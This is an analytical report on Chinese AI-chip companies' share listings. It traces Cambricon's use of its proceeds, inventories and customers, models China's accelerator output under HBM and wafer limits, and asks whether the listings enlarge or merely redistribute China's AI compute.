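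From the start of 2023 to September 2026, Cambricon made a combined profit of about 4.5 billion yuan, but its operations used 2.5 billion yuan more cash than they brought in. Most of the difference between profit and cash flow came from building up inventories of materials and chips.

### What became of the projects

Cambricon's report on its proceeds covers the projects up to the end of 2025, and a company notice from October 2026 updates the newest ones. Budgets are in millions of yuan.

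| Share sale | Project | Budget | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 listing | Cloud chip for running models; chip for smaller devices | – | Both closed in July 2023, with 315 million left over |
| 2023 placement | Chips on an advanced process | 718 | 86% spent by end of 2025; due May 2026 |
| | Chips on a well-established process | 700, cut to 450 | 74% spent by end of 2025; due May 2026 |
| | Processor technology for new uses | 219 | 62% spent by end of 2025; due May 2026 |
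| 2025 placement | Chips for large models | 2,054 | 24% spent by September 2026; due October 2028 |
| | Software for large models | 1,452 | 9% spent by September 2026; due October 2028 |
| | Working capital | 447 | All spent by end of 2025 |

Fifteen months after receiving the money from its 2023 share sale, Cambricon had used only 314 million of the 1,649 million yuan, according to its *2024年半年度募集资金存放与实际使用情况专项报告* (2024). The company reported no delay, but it had drawn up its plan in 2022, before it lost its manufacturer, so it may have had to rework the designs before it could spend much on them.

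In November 2024 shareholders let Cambricon move 250 million yuan from its project for chips on a well-established process to working capital. They also let it move the money left over from the 2020 listing, which it had put into that project a year earlier. Including interest, about 574 million yuan of research money became available to pay suppliers and other bills in the same quarter that sales took off.

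After the 2025 placement, Cambricon found another way around the earmarks. It borrowed 1 billion yuan of the idle proceeds for a year to use as working capital. It repaid the money on 22 October 2026, and the next day its board approved borrowing up to the same amount again. Together with the 447 million yuan set aside for working capital from the start, this made more than a third of the placement available for everyday business.

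In July 2026 Cambricon moved money from salaries to equipment within its two large-model projects. It cut the salary budget from 2,800 million yuan to 1,490 million and raised the equipment budget from 208 million to 1,368 million. The rest of the money cut from salaries went to trial production. The company said it needed more computing power for testing, new technology was making its programmers more productive, and rising memory prices had made servers and storage more expensive.

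The original salary budget was hard to spend from the start. It averaged 933 million yuan a year over three years, 1.5 times what Cambricon paid its whole research staff in 2025. The company increased its research staff from 792 in mid-2025 to 1,007 by mid-2026, but that was not nearly fast enough to use the budget. It also pays researchers partly in shares. In August it granted 944 employees the right to buy a total of 4 million shares at 750 yuan each, about 180 yuan below the market price two months later.

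In the first half of 2026 Cambricon paid shareholders a dividend of 632 million yuan, or 16 percent of what it had raised from investors the previous September, so it was evidently not desperate for cash.

### A new manufacturer

The US put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, ten months before Biren and Moore Threads, under the same Footnote 4, which covers chips from foreign foundries. Until then, TSMC had made Cambricon's main chips. Cambricon doesn't name its current foundry, but the TMTPost column that attributed roughly a tenth of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class wafers to Cambricon suggests it is SMIC.

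Cambricon now depends heavily on one supplier, most likely the foundry that makes its chips. Its accounts show that in 2025 it bought 4,198 million yuan of goods from this supplier, which was 55 percent of all its purchases and more than three times its 2024 revenue.

Nearly two years passed between Cambricon's addition to the US Entity List and the jump in its sales. The company had cash throughout, including the 1.65 billion yuan it raised in April 2023, so a lack of money can't explain most of the wait. Switching foundries is slow, and SMIC's process also had to become good enough to make large chips in quantity.

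### Why sales took off

Cambricon's revenue was 1,890 million yuan in the last quarter of 2025, 91 percent more than a year earlier, according to 华泰证券's *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026). Revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was therefore about 990 million yuan, or 84 percent of that year's total.

By the end of 2025 Cambricon had spent about 6 billion yuan on the cloud chips, basic software and boards it was still developing, 42 percent of it on software. Without that research it would have had little to sell, but years of research can't explain the timing of its revenue growth. Revenue rose ninefold from 2023 to 2025, while research spending was almost flat.

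Cambricon's managers don't seem to have expected the surge in revenue. In November 2023 they tied staff share awards to combined revenue of 2.6 billion yuan for 2024 and 2025, according to Cambricon's *关于2023年限制性股票激励计划预留授予部分第一个归属期符合归属条件的公告* (2026). Actual revenue was 7.7 billion yuan. Companies often set such targets low so that staff can reach them, but rarely as low as a third of what they go on to earn in revenue.

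The loss of Nvidia's chips also doesn't explain the timing of Cambricon's growth well. US export controls began in 2022, yet Cambricon's revenue fell slightly in 2023. When its sales jumped in late 2024, Nvidia was still selling the H20 in China, and the US didn't restrict that chip until April 2025. The controls gave customers a reason to look for a Chinese supplier, and have probably helped Cambricon keep them since.

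Even so, Cambricon has picked up only a small part of what Nvidia lost. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44 percent, or about 530,000 accelerators, in the first half of 2026, according to market data Zhang reported. Cambricon's 5 percent market share comes to roughly 100,000 accelerators in total.

Orders from internet companies explain the timing better. Four of Cambricon's five largest customers in 2025 were new, and they spent 4.522 billion yuan, equal to 85 percent of the year's revenue growth. Cambricon doesn't name them, but Huatai Securities attributes the growth in late 2025 to steady shipments to internet clients. Cambricon attributed its growth in the first half of 2026 to internet and financial companies. Wallstreetcn adds that Cambricon has benefited greatly from government policy favouring Chinese technology.

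Such customers can also leave. Huawei, Cambricon's first big customer, licensed Cambricon's processor designs for phones and then replaced them with its own. Alibaba and Baidu already design accelerators, and the top five customers made up 89 percent of Cambricon's revenue in 2025.

Cambricon needed chips to fill those orders. In 2025 it produced about 128,000 chips and boards, five times as many as the year before. At the end of 2024 its inventories were worth 1.5 times that year's revenue, so it had bought many of the materials before it made the sales.

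Supply probably also explains why growth then slowed. Revenue rose only 7 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while Nvidia's position in China worsened and Cambricon's inventories grew quickly. The company said raw materials accounted for most of the inventory growth. It may have had plenty of wafers but too little memory or packaging to finish the accelerators, or it may have been saving materials for later orders.

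Orders from internet companies best explain when Cambricon's sales jumped, and manufacturing capacity best explains how far they could rise. The share sales helped with both indirectly, by keeping the engineers employed until the customers came and by paying for some of the early inventory.

### Who pays for 11.7 billion yuan of stock?

Cambricon's inventories more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, and its prepayments to suppliers quadrupled to 3,044 million yuan. Together, the two made up two-thirds of its assets. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) takes this as a sign that the company is reserving suppliers' capacity on a large scale.

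Share sales paid for little of the increase. Inventories and prepayments rose by 9.0 billion yuan in those nine months, while the amount Cambricon owed for purchases rose by 5.7 billion, so credit covered nearly two-thirds of the increase. Most of that credit was in notes payable, which are written promises to pay a supplier on a set date. Suppliers and banks will give that kind of credit to a company that earns 1.4 billion yuan in a quarter, but they probably wouldn't have given it to Cambricon in 2023.

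If Cambricon sold all 11.7 billion yuan of its inventory at its 2025 profit margin, it would bring in about 26 billion yuan, more than seven times its third-quarter revenue. But customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, so Cambricon would bear most of the loss if they changed their minds. *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026) treats turning this inventory into revenue and cash as an important test of the business.

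Cambricon has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan of revenue for 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. To reach it, the company must average about 10 billion yuan a quarter from October 2026, nearly three times its latest quarterly revenue.

Cambricon is already behind what some analysts expected. In February, 张, 林 and 王 (2026), of Huatai Securities, forecast revenue of 16.9 billion yuan for 2026. Cambricon would have to more than double its quarterly sales in the last three months of the year to reach that. It has so much material in stock that the most likely obstacles are a missing component or slower orders, and more cash would not quickly fix either.

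### Can the newer companies repeat it?

Digitimes' *Moore Threads' record IPO echoes Cambricon's trajectory* compared Moore Threads' stock-market debut with Cambricon's path. Cambricon's history shows that a loss-making designer on the Entity List can become a large and profitable supplier. It is much weaker evidence of how likely that is, since people study Cambricon because it succeeded.

The newer companies have more money than Cambricon had at the same stage. Moore Threads raised 7.6 billion yuan in a single listing, nearly as much as Cambricon's three share sales combined.

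Moore Threads and MetaX are also much further along than Cambricon was after its listing. In the third quarter of 2026, Moore Threads had revenue of 1.55 billion yuan and MetaX had 1.5 billion, which puts them a little over a year behind Cambricon. Moore Threads made almost as much in that quarter as the 1.65 to 1.75 billion yuan it had forecast for the whole first half, according to *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026). Neither company needs the money from its listing to survive years without customers, so both can spend more of it on supplies.

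They will find those supplies harder to get. Cambricon could use TSMC for more than two years after it listed, and it had to turn to Chinese manufacturers before most of its present rivals. Moore Threads and Biren lost access to TSMC long before they listed, and many chipmakers now compete for SMIC's advanced wafers.

Cambricon is one of those rivals. At the end of September 2026, it had 14.7 billion yuan in inventories and prepayments. Three months earlier, Moore Threads had 4.9 billion and Biren had 2.7 billion. Cambricon's profit for the first nine months of 2026 was almost as much as MetaX raised in its listing. Cambricon can now pay for its place in the queue with profits and credit, while Biren sold more shares to raise the money.

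## How much do the listings add to China's total AI compute?

The listings probably add little to China's AI compute in 2026 and 2027. Four of the listed GPU makers supply roughly 5 percent of the accelerators sold in China, and the national total depends mostly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which their money can't quickly increase. Until their next designs arrive around 2028, most of the wafers and memory they secure would otherwise go to other Chinese chip designers.

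### How big the GPU makers are

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX had combined revenue of about 5.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai. China's AI-chip market was worth 303.9 billion yuan in 2025, according to a Frost & Sullivan estimate cited by MetaX. The four companies' revenue equals 3.4 percent of half that amount, but their actual share was smaller because the market has grown since. Frost & Sullivan expects the market to approach 1.6 trillion yuan by 2030, and its growth rate implies about 434 billion for 2026, which would make their share 2.4 percent.

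Foreign companies, mainly Nvidia, take a large part of that market, so the four GPU makers have a larger share when compared only with other Chinese suppliers. Zhang reported an estimate that China supplied 6 percent of a world market worth 1.39 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 83 billion yuan. The four had about 6 percent of that 83 billion. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Half of that is nearly eight times what the four earned in the first half of the year.

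Revenue is a poor guide to how much computing power these companies delivered. September's price rises, for example, increased several makers' revenue per chip without adding any compute. MetaX's revenue also includes servers, and Moore Threads' includes graphics products.

A dollar also buys different amounts of compute from different companies. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit calculation per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

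Counting accelerators would be better, but the four companies don't publish how many they ship. Cambricon earned about 50,000 yuan for each chip or board it produced in 2025. At that price, 5.2 billion yuan would equal about 104,000 accelerators. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's note, reports that the market researcher IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the half-year, so the four would have had about 5 percent of shipments.

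Of those accelerators, IDC counts 991,000 as GPUs. Nvidia shipped 678,000, which leaves at most 313,000 for all other GPU makers, or 16 percent of the accelerator market. The four probably sold far fewer, because 313,000 would mean an average price below 17,000 yuan, which is very low for a data-centre accelerator.

If the four companies did sell 104,000 accelerators in the half-year, and each had a peak speed of 300 teraflops, their combined theoretical speed equaled that of about 31,000 Nvidia H100s. Huawei's output over the same period equaled about 440,000 H100s, assuming it was half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

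### A simple model of national output

To make an accelerator, a company needs good logic dies (the processor silicon), HBM stacks and a packaging slot. The number of accelerators China can make in a year, N, is the smallest of three quantities:

N = min(L/l, H/h, P/p)

L, H and P are the year's supply of dies, stacks and slots, and l, h and p are what one accelerator needs of each. Useful compute, C, is then

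C = N × s × u

where s is an accelerator's peak speed compared with an H100, and u is its utilisation compared with an Nvidia chip's. C is a number of H100-equivalents. An accelerator with half the speed and 90 percent of the utilisation counts as 0.45.

The example accelerator uses two dies of 400 square millimetres each (about the size Huawei chose for the Ascend 950), six HBM stacks and one packaging slot. Published supply estimates differ widely, so the model has a low and a high case for each year.

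The low case for dies uses TMTPost's figure of 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, counts each chip as one die and assumes no growth in 2027. The high case is based on SMIC's advanced capacity, which SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. A finished Ascend takes about eight months from the start of its wafer, according to a JP Morgan estimate in The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. The model therefore uses 45,000 wafers a month for accelerators finished in 2026 and 60,000 for those finished in 2027. It assumes that half the wafers go to accelerators and that each of those wafers yields 96 good dies, which corresponds to 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

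Memory for 2026 comes mostly from old foreign stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough left for about 430,000 of its older Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. That gives a low case of 3.4 million stacks. The high case of about 5 million also includes newly smuggled memory and Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese producers. That forecast now looks too high, because CXMT began volume production only in November.

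The low case for 2027 is Morgan Stanley's estimate that Chinese HBM3E will be enough for 800,000 accelerators. The high case uses SemiAnalysis' forecast, which Epoch AI adopts, that CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a month at the end of 2027. If it takes five months to get from wafer to finished accelerator and the yield is 40 percent, this gives about 9.6 million stacks. Neither 2027 case includes foreign memory.

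The packagers' capacity is unknown, so the table shows how many interposer wafers they would have to process each month to keep up, again assuming 25 interposers per wafer and a 90 percent yield. If they can't process that many, packaging becomes the binding limit.

| Case | Dies allow | HBM allows | Interposer wafers needed a month | Binding limit | Useful compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
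| 2026, low | 1.3 million | 0.57 million | 2,100 | HBM | 0.13 million |
| 2026, high | 13 million | 0.83 million | 3,100 | HBM | 0.37 million |
| 2027, low | 1.3 million | 0.80 million | 3,000 | HBM | 0.18 million |
| 2027, high | 17 million | 1.6 million | 5,900 | HBM | 0.72 million |

The low cases assume 30 percent of an H100's speed and 75 percent of Nvidia's utilisation. The high cases assume 50 and 90 percent. Both utilisation figures are close to results researchers measured on MetaX's chips.

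HBM is the tightest limit in all four cases. The high figures for dies are far above anything China ships, so at least one of the assumptions behind them must be too generous. But those figures would have to be more than ten times too high for dies to become the tightest limit.

The low cases leave far fewer dies to spare, which helps explain why so many companies are competing for SMIC's wafers. Huawei planned to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026 with slower memory, probably similar to the LPDDR in phones. Those chips need no HBM but use 1.5 million dies. In the low case for 2026, that leaves 1.1 million dies, enough for 550,000 accelerators with HBM, slightly fewer than the memory supply allows. Designers who avoid the HBM shortage are therefore soon limited by the supply of wafers. Dies would also be the limit in 2027 if memory supply matches the high case and die supply matches the low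 case.

The 950PRs would add roughly 0.3 million H100-equivalents to the 2026 totals, though their slow memory makes them much less useful for generating text.

### What doubling the budgets would change

Doubling the four GPU makers' research budgets would cost about 5.3 billion yuan a year at the early-2026 rate of spending. In the low case for 2027, China has enough HBM for 800,000 accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to take 70 percent of CXMT's output that year. If Huawei took the same share of China's total HBM supply, the other designers would have enough for 240,000 accelerators. If the GPU makers got a quarter of that, which is generous given their sales, they would have enough for 60,000.

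| Use of the extra money | GPU makers' accelerators | Everyone else's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 740,000 | 800,000 |
| Outbidding others for twice as much HBM | 120,000 | 680,000 | 800,000 |
| A redesign with four stacks instead of six | 90,000 | 740,000 | 830,000 |
| The redesign plus better software | 90,000, doing the work of 108,000 | 740,000 | 830,000, doing the work of 848,000 |

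If the companies spend the extra money outbidding other designers, they double their own output without increasing China's total. The redesign adds 30,000 accelerators. If better software also raises utilisation from 75 to 90 percent of Nvidia's, the combined gain is equivalent to 48,000 accelerators, or 6 percent of the national total.

That estimate is favourable, because each redesigned accelerator would have less memory and so would do less work in many jobs than the table suggests. A company that started the redesign now also couldn't sell the new accelerator in 2027. Software is the only part that could help within a year.

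Doubling the purchasing budget as well would help the companies compete for memory, but CXMT is not short of cash, so the extra money probably wouldn't increase its output. It could raise China's total compute if it brought in more foreign memory. Foreign memory matters more to the GPU makers in 2026 than CXMT's does. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, all designers except Huawei would together get enough CXMT memory for only about 70,000 accelerators, even if each accelerator used just four stacks.

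### Why the forecasts disagree

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

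Export-control researchers are at least as pessimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output. That implies Huawei's starting production is below 0.5 percent of Nvidia's 2027 output. The two groups' forecasts are not fully independent of policy, since the Council uses its figures to argue for keeping the controls, but the gap is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

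TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the investment bank Bernstein projects about 50 percent for Huawei and 8 percent for Nvidia. These are shares of the Chinese market, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output.

They are harder to reconcile with IDC's estimate that Nvidia had 34 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. TrendForce forecasts that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026. Even if Nvidia had shipped nothing after June, its 678,000 chips would be almost 14 percent of that total, more than TrendForce's forecast leaves for all foreign companies. To meet the forecast, domestic companies would have to ship about 3.2 million chips in the second half, more than twice as many as in the first.

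The figures most likely differ because the firms count different things. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (箫雨, 2026) points out that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it included. TrendForce covers only "high-end" chips and may leave out many of the Nvidia products in IDC's total. It may also count dies, in which case a two-die accelerator would count twice. Epoch AI's approach is the most useful of these for estimating China's compute because it adjusts for each chip's speed, but it models only Huawei.

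### How market share can rise while compute stays scarce

If Nvidia had shipped nothing to China in the first half of 2026, domestic companies' share of the market would have been close to 100 percent, even though China would have had about a third fewer accelerators. Market share measures who supplied the chips customers could get, so it can rise simply because a foreign supplier leaves.

Both governments have pushed the share in that direction. The US limits what Nvidia may sell, and Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import even the chips the US allows, according to 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*. Beijing is also encouraging the use of domestic chips. These policies bring the GPU makers customers without supplying the memory or wafers they need.

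Domestic output is growing as well. Nine of the 11 Chinese companies IDC tracks increased their shipments from a year earlier, and Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* says the gap between the computing power China wants and what it can get is widening, and describes access to advanced manufacturing, HBM and packaging as severely constrained.

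A count of units also doesn't show which work the chips can do. Domestic companies had passed half of the market by July, but Nvidia still dominated training for the most advanced models, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

### China's compute beside America's

In the same 2026 estimate, China had 6 percent of the world's supply of AI chips by value and the US had about 94 percent, while China accounted for 20 to 30 percent of demand. The supply figures count chips by the company that designs and sells them, and many of the American ones are made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. China has filled part of the gap between its supply and demand with imports. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics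 of AI*.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute (likely range 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world's total. This includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the US rule of November 2026 makes harder to get.

Smuggling is another large source of compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of its total compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 20 times the theoretical output of the four GPU makers in the first half of 2026.

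Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

### What Nvidia may sell, and what it sells

In January 2026 the US began reviewing, case by case, applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China, subject to security conditions, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia had to route the chips through the US, which collected a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

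Few H200s arrived at first. In mid-July a US official said that deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The US had approved up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese company, but ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 by late August, according to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

This makes IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first half of the year puzzling, since very few of them can have been licensed H200s. The figure may include weaker products, older stock or chips that entered China without a licence.

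Licensed sales then jumped to $2.4 billion in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had US approval when it stopped. At the end of 2026, Nvidia is allowed to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers but isn't shipping them.

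At an assumed $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion China spent on licensed purchases in one quarter would have bought about 80,000 H200s. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so those chips would have given China more than twice the theoretical computing speed that the four GPU makers supplied in six months. The purchases made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

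The halt should help the GPU makers sell what they can make, and may let them charge more, but it doesn't add to China's supply of AI compute. Resumed sales would add far more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if China received 3 million H200s in 2026, its own chipmakers would need until at least 2028 or 2029 to match them. The licences delivered far fewer chips than that.

### Do the listings enlarge supply or redistribute it?

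The best argument that the listings enlarge supply is that better chip designs can get more compute from the same scarce inputs. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor uses two of about 400. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would yield about five accelerators with the older dies or 21 with the newer ones. Even if each accelerator's speed fell in proportion to its die area, the smaller dies would more than double the compute from each wafer. Listed companies can spend research money on similar improvements, and several designers may try ideas that Huawei would not.

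The companies' orders might also persuade suppliers to build more capacity. They are less likely to change SMIC's plans, because it already has more orders than it can fill and is waiting for machines. They could matter more to CXMT, which still has to decide how much of its growing capacity to give to HBM in 2028 and after. Huawei is designing its own HBM, so CXMT would be taking a risk if it built a large HBM business around that one customer. Firm orders from MetaX or Biren for standard HBM would reduce that risk.

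Competition may bring further gains, because a customer with several suppliers can bargain over prices, insist on better software, and keep working if one supplier fails. Huawei can't meet all its orders, so some customers might otherwise buy nothing. But these benefits are hard to measure, and none of them produces more HBM in 2027.

However, companies that bid for a fixed supply of memory mostly raise its price, and they can also move it to a less productive use. Six HBM stacks support less calculation beside a 300-teraflop processor than beside a 500-teraflop one. At those speeds, if the GPU makers outbid Huawei for enough memory to build 10,000 accelerators, China's total theoretical computing speed falls by about 2,000 H100-equivalents. The loss would be much smaller for generating text, because speed there depends mostly on the memory.

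Splitting production among many companies is expensive, too. In the low case for 2027, Huawei's rivals have memory for 240,000 accelerators. If eight designers shared it equally, each could make 30,000. At the C600's planned budget, a design would cost each company about 45,700 yuan per accelerator, nearly as much as Cambricon earned per chip or board in 2025. If all 240,000 accelerators used one design, it would cost 5,700 yuan per accelerator. Selling each design for more than a year reduces the difference, but each design also uses scarce wafers for trial runs.

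In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued that China's domestic chips were spread across too many AI developers for any of them to train a model at the largest scale. More GPU makers could make this worse, because clusters that mix different companies' chips are inefficient for training.

The case for redistribution is stronger for 2026 and 2027, because new designs will arrive too late and the memory supply is nearly fixed, but the balance should shift after that. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese memory on Huawei's side. It expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. If this forecast is right, better processors will matter more just as the first chips designed mainly with listing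 money are due.

### Would the state or private investors have paid anyway?

China's government has far more money for chips than these listings raised. The third phase of its national chip fund, Big Fund III, has 344 billion yuan, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an unsigned reference site. That is about 15 times what Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren raised from their listings and Biren's later placing. The state could therefore have replaced the stock-market money.

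State-linked and private investors backed these companies before they listed. MetaX's shareholders include well-known Chinese venture-capital firms and investment funds linked to local development zones in Shanghai and Nanjing. Moore Threads' operations used about as much cash between 2022 and 2025 as its listing raised. The listing came in the last month of that period, so earlier investors and lenders must have provided most of the cash it used.

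But those investors expected to sell their shares one day. The Wire China described investors as keen to back companies whose success is central to the government's economic plans. The possibility of a listing is a large part of the appeal of such investments. Without an open stock market, private funds would probably have invested less, and at lower valuations. State funds also have many other uses for their money, including the factories that make the chips.

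In return for its money, a state fund might have pressed several GPU makers to merge or share a software platform, which would have reduced the cost of split production. It could also have backed the wrong company. Public investors avoided choosing among the companies by funding all of them, and left customers to decide which would survive.

Most of the design work would probably have gone ahead without the listings, though more slowly and perhaps at fewer companies. It is harder to imagine a venture or state fund giving Biren another 6 billion yuan within six months to pay suppliers early. The listings made the biggest difference to the companies' ability to buy supplies in advance, but this use of the money adds the least to China's total compute while memory is short.
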